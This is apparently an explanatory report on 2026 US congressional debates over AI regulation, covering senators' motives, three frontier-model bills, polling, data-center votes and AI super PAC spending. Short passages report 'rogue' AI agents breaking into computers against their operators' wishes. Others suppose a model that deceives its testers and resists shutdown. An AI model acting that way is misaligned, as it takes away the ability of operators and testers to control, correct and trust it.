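Worries about corporate power don't depend on AI escaping human control. An AI system that always obeyed its owners might make them more powerful than one that sometimes disobeyed. Even effective safety tests would therefore do little to satisfy a senator who worries mainly about Elon Musk's power.

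### Children and families

Senators have agreed most clearly about the danger AI poses to children. The Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act in April 2026. The bill's main sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, could point to families whose children had already died or hurt themselves, so their colleagues did not have to decide whether a predicted harm would happen.

Sanders has used this reason to reach people who might not otherwise listen to him. In a Fox News op-ed on September 1, 2026, he argued for a worldwide AI pause, citing children's mental health along with jobs, electricity bills and environmental damage. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* points out that he did not say how governments would define or enforce the pause.

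Such votes are weak evidence of senators' views on frontier models, because a company could obey the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors and still train a model that breaks into other companies' computers.

### Loss of control

On April 29, 2026, Sanders hosted a discussion between American and Chinese AI researchers on existential risk. He said that the world's richest and most powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The remark combines his fear of the technology with his older complaint about its owners. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, described existential risk as a growing concern on both the left and the pro-Trump right, but wrote that Sanders was the only prominent politician calling for serious international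 cooperation to reduce it.

The July break-ins made this danger easier to discuss. In their September letter, which Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc they could cause. On September 16, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI, nearly three months before Slotkin did. Warren, Slotkin and Sanders all caucus with the Democrats. Hawley has included loss of control in a bill, but he wants the government to test for it rather than stop development.

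The break-ins are good evidence that AI agents can act against their operators' wishes and do damage before anyone stops them. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require agents that humans could not shut down at all and that could kill almost everyone. Sanders often moves from one claim to the other without explaining how they are connected.

### Competition with China

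Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15, 2026, that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China." Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who helped run Schumer's forums, had made the same argument in the Senate in April 2023, soon after a group of researchers and executives called for a six-month pause. He said that stopping while competitors moved ahead was the greater risk. Rounds accepts that AI has dangers but gives more weight to the danger of a rival having better systems.

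National security is therefore a reason both for and against regulation. Romney feared that terrorists could misuse American models, while Johnson and Rounds fear what China could do if its models were better than American ones.

Slotkin's plan partly answers them because it would slow both countries. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, the low end of David Sacks's estimate, and stops while China continues at full speed. The lead disappears in six months. If losing American chips cut China's pace in half, the lead would last a year. The real gain would probably be smaller, since China can smuggle chips or make its own, and a cutoff would take time to slow China down.

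Amodei of Anthropic reasons similarly. Newsweek reports that he thinks China is unlikely to join a global pause, so he wants democracies to regulate how fast their own companies develop AI, and to hold China back by controlling chip exports and improving security at AI laboratories.

A senator who worried only about China could reject Slotkin's pause and still vote for her halt to chip sales. Opponents who warn about China but are willing to keep selling it chips have a weaker argument.

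### The cost to innovation

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee that received all the bills on frontier models described so far, thinks regulation is more likely to slow American companies than to make anyone safer. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that get in the way of their AI products. Still, a year later he was helping to write Thune and Klobuchar's bill.

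House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told reporters in June 2026 that he was "against any form of preventing innovation in America." Trump made a more concrete economic case in his September post, predicting that AI and data centers would do more for economic development than oil or the internet. He also complained that Google wanted to build a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

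How much a rule would slow innovation depends on the rule. A pause would stop the leading companies' main work. Tests that apply only to a few very large models would take some of those companies' time and staff, and would require nothing of most other companies. Making the same objection to both overstates the burden of the tests. George Whitesides, a California Democrat in the House, told Newsweek that people too often present doing nothing and banning AI as the only options, which he called "a false choice."

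### Who would write the rules?

Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that Congress can regulate AI companies. He says that technology executives write the laws meant to govern them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a reply to Amodei, quoted in Newsweek. Rules that the leading companies help write may also protect them from competition, since a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford lawyers and testers that a new firm cannot.

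Sanders worries about the same money. In September he challenged AI executives to stop funding the political groups that attack candidates who want strict rules. Massie concludes that only a president and cabinet can fix the problem, but Sanders thinks Congress still can.

Trump is suspicious of the executives for another reason. In his September post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," and concluded that the danger must be a hoax. Axios reported that other skeptics consider predictions of doom a form of advertising, because such predictions make the product sound extraordinarily powerful.

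These suspicions are reasonable when the only evidence is an executive's prediction, but they don't explain the July break-ins, which exposed OpenAI to embarrassment and a lawsuit. If executives can't be trusted, that is also a reason to have someone else write the rules.

### Doubt about the danger

Some officials do not believe the warnings. In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering," and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk. Johnson said in September 2026 that concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated.

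The best argument that the danger of AI is exaggerated is that nobody can test a prediction of extinction in advance, and that AI has so far brought many benefits and nothing close to a global catastrophe. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who gives a confident date for the end of humanity, but not to oppose testing, which is how the government would find out whether the danger is exaggerated.

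### Divisions within the parties

Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans do, but views vary widely within each party (Touchberry, 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*).

Among Republican senators, Hawley wants mandatory testing, Tillis wants the industry to write its own rules first, and Cruz wants to remove existing rules. House Republicans disagree too. Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a bill that would require large developers to publish their safety plans and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Scalise supports overriding state laws but said he would look to a different Republican for AI legislation.

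Trahan's own party gave her a worse reception. On the day she and Obernolte released their draft in June 2026, a House Democratic commission on AI led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." But by September, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

Senate Democrats are also divided. Amy Klobuchar has been negotiating with Thune and Cruz. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of those talks in mid-September. She opposes a light-touch approach and, in a Senate speech, demanded independent testing.

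Before the September warnings, few Democrats with national ambitions wanted to discuss pausing AI. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates in August whether they supported Sanders's call to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026).

### Three plans compared

Romney, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Sanders have proposed the most detailed Senate plans for frontier models.

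| | Romney and others (December 2024) | Hawley and Blumenthal (September 2025) | Sanders (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that is general-purpose or designed for a sensitive field | Starting to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or owning or substantially modifying one | For the pause, training with 10²⁵ or more operations; for the ban, superintelligence or any one of six "precursor" traits |
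| Who enforces it | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department runs the tests; the bill does not say who imposes fines | New cabinet-level department |
| Strongest sanction | 10 years in prison | Fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum | 20 years in prison for individuals; forced dissolution for companies |
| Approach to China | Checks on foreign buyers of chips and cloud computing; protection of model weights from theft | Tests whether foreign adversaries could use a model as a weapon; no export controls | International agreement to ban superintelligence, backed by export controls |
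| State law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |

All three plans single out the most powerful models, put a federal agency in charge of examining them, and make some duties compulsory before anyone has been hurt. Johnson and Trump prefer to rely on companies' promises to behave well, which none of the plans does.

None of the plans deals with state law either, including the U.S. Senate texts of Romney's bill and of Hawley and Blumenthal's. When a federal law does not address state law, courts generally let state laws stand unless they conflict with it. A company could therefore satisfy the Energy Department and still have to meet stricter rules in California. The sponsors avoided a fight with the states, but they also left out the override of state laws that Scalise and much of the industry most want from a federal law.

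The plans would differ greatly in how they treat a model that deceives its testers and resists being switched off but has no unusual knowledge of weapons or hacking. The office that Romney's bill would have created could not have prohibited the model, because the bill covered only weapons and cyber risks. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would report the problem, but the company could still release the model. Sanders's bill would ban anyone from possessing it.

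Romney's proposed office could prohibit the release of a model that always obeys its operators but would help an amateur make a nerve agent. Sanders would also ban it, since helping to design chemical weapons is one of his listed traits. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would again only write a report. Their bill has the widest range of tests, but it is the only one that gives officials no power to act on a bad result.

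Supporters of Romney's approach would reject Sanders's pause because it would stop every large model, safe or not, and they want American companies to stay ahead. Sanders's supporters could fairly say that Romney ignored the danger they fear most. Someone who agrees with Hawley might reject Romney's bill because it lets companies run their own tests, and Sanders's because it bans models before the government has tested them.

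Lawmakers may also disagree about secrecy. Hawley and Blumenthal's tests would be classified, but Trahan wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety where the public can see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus."

### Alliances outside Congress

Outside Congress, people with even less in common signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, five Nobel laureates, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed it, as did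 Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter.

The statement was easier to sign than a bill would have been. It did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, how public support would be measured, or what would happen to a company that ignored the ban. It also allowed for the ban to be lifted, whereas Sanders's bill would make the ban permanent.

Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organized the statement, hosted the event for several hundred people. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders told them (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie." Bannon spoke next and, in language Sanders might also have used, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs."

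*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before addressing regulation at home. They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders was about to introduce a bill, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

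Sanders's and Bannon's positions on China are partly compatible. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it, and Sanders's bills include export controls. But a treaty requires some trust that the other side will keep it, or a way to check, and Bannon's approach would make both difficult.

The next day, 20 organizations sent a joint letter to Thune and Schumer. The signers included Public Citizen and Common Cause from the left, the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Five people also signed as individuals, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which had criticized Romney's framework in 2024.

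In the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the other groups demanded that the government set binding safety standards, because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety." They also demanded mandatory independent evaluations and that states remain free to add stricter rules.

Neither bipartisan Senate plan meets all of these demands. Romney's bill would have set some binding standards but relied on companies to run the main test. Hawley and Blumenthal's plan includes independent testing, where feasible, but does not require a model to be safe. Sanders's plan comes closest, although the letter does not ask for a pause or a ban. The groups called their demands a minimum, and they probably would have gathered fewer signatures if they had asked for more.

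These alliances are also less separate than they look, because the Future of Life Institute organized the statement and the conference and signed the letter. It has shown that people from the left and right will appear together in public, but none of these events required a Republican senator to vote for anything.

### Is this a coalition?

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* predicted in the spring of 2026 that it would be hard to build a broad coalition of AI skeptics. The senators who tried to write a bipartisan safety bill that September soon disagreed about how far it should go, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by the end of the month it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

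Senators can vote for the same bill for different reasons. One who fears a biological weapon, one who distrusts Elon Musk and one who fears losing control of AI could all vote to let independent experts test the largest models. The parties have cooperated under pressure before. Solender points to major laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that both supported in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol.

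It matters more whether each senator would accept a compromise over no law at all. Many supporters of strict rules would not accept just any bill. Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and the House Democrats who rejected Trahan's draft thought it was not even a basis for talks. Waiting makes sense if they expect more power in the next Congress. Slotkin told TIME that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," so she may not be in a hurry to settle for what they will accept.

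By this standard, the senators who fear AI are not yet a coalition, though mandatory testing might make them one. Testing fits what Hawley, Blumenthal and Cantwell have asked for, and Sanders could support it without giving up his ban. To get 60 votes, they would probably also need Republicans whose views are closer to those of Cruz and Rounds, who might want Congress to override state laws in return. If they made that concession, they would lose some of the Democrats and most of the groups that signed the September letter.

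## Do voters of both parties want AI regulated, and has it affected elections?

Most voters in both parties tell pollsters they want the government to regulate AI, but very few choose a candidate for that reason. In November 2026, local voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them, mainly because they worried about electricity prices. Groups funded by AI companies and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional campaigns that year, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost.

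### What people tell pollsters

The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek. In the same poll, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. The 91% figure is of limited use because "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and respondents didn't have to accept any tradeoff to endorse them. Supporters of voluntary guidelines and supporters of Sanders's ban could both say yes.

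In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) reported that Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough about AI. By March 2026, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Hickok and Rotenberg report that in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited.

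Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Eighty percent said yes, while only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans, which puts Republican voters much closer to Hawley's position on regulation than to Trump's.

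Two polls from the summer of 2026 asked about specific policies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% of all respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

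| Pollster | What people were asked to support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, via Newsweek | Safety guardrails for AI | 91% in favor |
| Verasight | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% in favor |
| Verasight | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% in favor |
| Gallup | Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80%, against 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 78% to 8% |
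| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards instead of a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required review instead of voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Standards led by government instead of companies | 62% to 24% |

The pollsters asked different groups differently worded questions, so comparisons within one poll are more reliable than comparisons between polls. In Verasight's survey, support was nine points lower when the government could block a system as well as have it reviewed, though both versions were very popular. The two versions differ in roughly the same way as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which only produces a report, and Romney's, which let officials prohibit a release.

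The AI Policy Institute's wording probably favored the answer it preferred. It described mandatory standards in detail, as measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the alternative of no regulation put all the responsibility on users, which few people would choose. The choice between standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's was fairer, and 21% chose the ban. Some of the other 79% may have liked both options, but Sanders's position is the first choice of a minority, and Hawley's is closer to what most people want.

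### Pauses, bans and China

Gallup's respondents accepted slower development, but Gallup did not ask whether they would accept losing to China, the outcome Speaker Johnson warns of. A voter might be willing to wait two years for a better chatbot and still object to a Chinese company building it first. Support for rules would probably fall if a pollster mentioned China, and support for a pause that bound only American companies would probably fall further.

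Six in ten registered voters think AI use is moving too quickly in the United States, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. These voters do not necessarily want the law to stop a company from training its next model.

A July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) suggests that most people don't reject AI itself. In the survey, 49.5% of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. About 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI given what it could do.

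People who want AI regulated also distrust those who would write the rules. In the Fox poll, 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority, 57%, were confident, perhaps because Trump was president. In Verasight's survey, a plurality of 43% thought that rules drafted by AI companies would mainly benefit those companies, while 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

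### Agreeing with a policy and voting on it

In a Fox News poll from May, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Many of those voters must have considered other issues more urgent. Pollsters ask about one policy at a time, so respondents can support it without giving up anything else. In an election, voters have to choose between two candidates who disagree about abortion, taxes, immigration and Trump, and they may not know what either candidate thinks about AI.

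After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

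Suppose a state has 100,000 voters, and 80% want safety rules, as in Gallup's survey, but only 1% vote on the issue, as in Cygnal's. If 80% of those 1,000 issue voters also want the rules, the candidate who supports them gets 800 votes and the opponent gets 200, a difference of 600 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. This overstates the issue's effect, since many of the 800 would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

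Given these numbers, a senator can ignore a policy with 80% support at little risk. A small group that cares intensely, such as donors or an industry, can matter more than a large majority that cares only a little. However, a 0.6-point difference would decide a very close race, and more people could start basing their votes on AI.

### What the exit polls measured

NBC's exit poll from the November 2026 midterms seems to contradict Cygnal. Hickok and Rotenberg cite it as showing that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result, but describes the factor more narrowly as AI data centers and adds that they were not the most crucial issue. The 56% would include voters who were angry only about a data center being built near them, so it is weak evidence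 about what voters think of frontier models.

The two results are compatible because voters can call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. When an NBC poll in October asked voters for the single top issue facing the country, 3% named AI data centers. Economic issues came first in NBC's exit polls, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026).

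Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country." Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail. The exit polls are consistent with both claims if Sanders was counting data centers as part of AI.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that 3% is a lot for a subject that nobody would have ranked first in 2024. It also points out that voters mostly fear data centers will raise electricity prices, so some of the anger about them would show up in polls as worry about the cost of living. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), the pollster Alex Lundry uses much the same reasoning to reach the opposite main conclusion, that it was an affordability election in which data centers were "the part of it voters could see."

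### Data centers are a different issue from catastrophic risk

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, all tracked by Lundry, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side received 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where the measure concerned the review of large industrial projects and did not use the words "data center." Support for restriction averaged 76% on measures that used those words and 64% on the rest.

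These votes are better evidence than a poll because a town that turns down a data center gives up tax revenue and construction jobs. But the 260,000 voters were not a cross-section of the country, since measures usually get on local ballots where people are already upset, and 21 of the 47 measures were in Ohio.

The opposition crossed party lines. According to Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

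PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer. Critics complained about noise, property values, water and utility bills. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Hearing that the buildings help run Netflix and GPS did little to persuade them, since those services already seemed to work fine.

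None of these complaints is about a model that deceives its operators or helps someone make a pathogen. A technology company could satisfy a homeowner who fears higher bills by paying for its own power plant or building in the next county. Neither would reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, because neither would make the model less dangerous. Hawley and Blumenthal's tests, meanwhile, would not lower anyone's electric bill. Sanders's proposed data center moratorium is unusual because it would appeal to both groups.

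The two worries may still reinforce each other. Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings, and that executives' public warnings have made the anxiety worse. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI did. Jobs were part of this. Young union members in Michigan asked him what would become of the careers they were just starting. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May 2026 and found that most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

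Data centers were the AI issue that most angered voters of both parties in 2026, but they were also the one that most divided Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

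### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest one focused on AI, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its biggest donors. The group wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

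Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic also announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026), but barred it from spending the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both networks accept some guardrails, such as protections for children, and they disagree most sharply about whether Congress should override state laws.

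They modeled themselves on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish opponents and reward friends. Sledge calculated from federal filings that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan.

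The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June, which Alex Bores lost. Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

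Before the vote, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single junior member would have little influence on federal AI law. The groups were spending so much on one seat, she said, to send a message to other candidates who were thinking about taking a position. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it opposed, but the message was unclear because the nominee, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views.

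After that, both networks became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

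The table shows the New York primary and some of the competitive races listed in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It includes three smaller groups. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran at least one ad promoting AI. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules. You Can Push Back is a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation, though a cryptocurrency billionaire funds it.

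| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Republican Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
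| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Republican Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |
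| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans; You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Democrat Manny Rutinel in the primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Republican Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won both |

The figure for South Carolina is Stan's. White counted nearly $4.1 million there and Newsweek $4.5 million.

Win rates are a poor way to judge crypto and AI groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who were going to win anyway, and safe seats also raised Leading the Future's rate. The claim that AI money hurt the candidates it supported also needs care. White found that crypto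 and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race.

### Did AI change any results?

South Carolina's Senate race is the best evidence that AI regulation has affected an election. Graham was a sitting Republican senator in a conservative state, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline." The ads also accused Graham of serving Trump and neglecting the cost of living, so it is unclear which accusation worked. Andrews might have won without mentioning data centers.

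Democrats did very well nearly everywhere, including in places where AI money played no obvious part. White's account of the Texas Senate race mentions crypto spending but none from AI groups, and the Republican, Ken Paxton, lost 55% to 43%, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans lost whether their money came from groups that want light AI rules or groups that want strict ones. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, Republicans backed by the groups that want strict rules should have done better, so party is a simpler explanation for the results.

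Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that their support for AI led to their defeat, because their party's average score on data centers already leaned toward boosting, and members in swing seats lose more often in a bad year for their party whatever they think of AI.

Reason concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which counts against its own theory. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue did less to distinguish Democrats from their opponents. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult districts were more willing to raise the subject. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar districts, or show the ads to some randomly chosen voters and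 not to others.

Even when AI money helps a candidate win, voters may not be making a judgment about AI. Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a House candidate. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China" but never explicitly referred to artificial intelligence, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Gober won the nomination, but his voters can't have been endorsing a policy on frontier models, because nobody had presented one to them.

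Politicians' beliefs about elections can also change policy. Mamo noticed that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more skeptical of data centers as Election Day approached. Abbott still lost, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. Other candidates will probably take the same position, whether or not it won these Democrats any votes.

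A senator who wants to regulate frontier models has less electoral evidence to rely on, because no midterm candidate clearly won or lost over catastrophic risk. The midterms did weaken AI companies' threat to end the career of anyone who crossed them. The heavy spending against Bores was meant to make that threat credible. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, more than twice what it had spent to beat him.

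## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1 to protect state AI laws, and what has happened since?

The vote was lopsided because senators with different aims agreed on July 1, 2025, to delete one clause from a budget bill. The clause was meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Some senators wanted to protect their own states' laws, and others worried about broadband grants. The clause's author also voted to remove it once he had failed to save it.

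Since then, Republican leaders have tried and failed to override state AI laws through the defense bill, and President Trump has targeted those laws by executive order. In the House, a Republican and a Democrat have proposed a trade in which the largest AI developers would accept federal safety duties and states would lose some of their power to regulate them. No version of that trade had become law by early December 2026.

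### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The package included what Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) describes as a sweeping ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and automated decision-making. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force, and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

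Supporters of the ban argued that many different state laws would slow American companies and help China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Ted Cruz at a hearing that it was very hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

The budget bill also offered a way around the filibuster, because the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken it. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money, so that states could keep regulating AI if they gave up certain funds. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that his version complied,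 according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

Senators disagreed about how much money a state would give up. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version affected only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the text still put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Split equally among the states, the smaller sum is $10 million each, which California could turn down fairly easily, while the larger is $840 million each, which few governors could refuse.

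Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her son's death, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability."

### The deal that collapsed

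Over the last weekend of June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who had opposed his text. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

Critics pointed out that, despite the exemptions, a state could still lose the right to enforce a law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law requiring chatbot companies to check their users' ages is a burden, and the companies would have argued that it was an undue one. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

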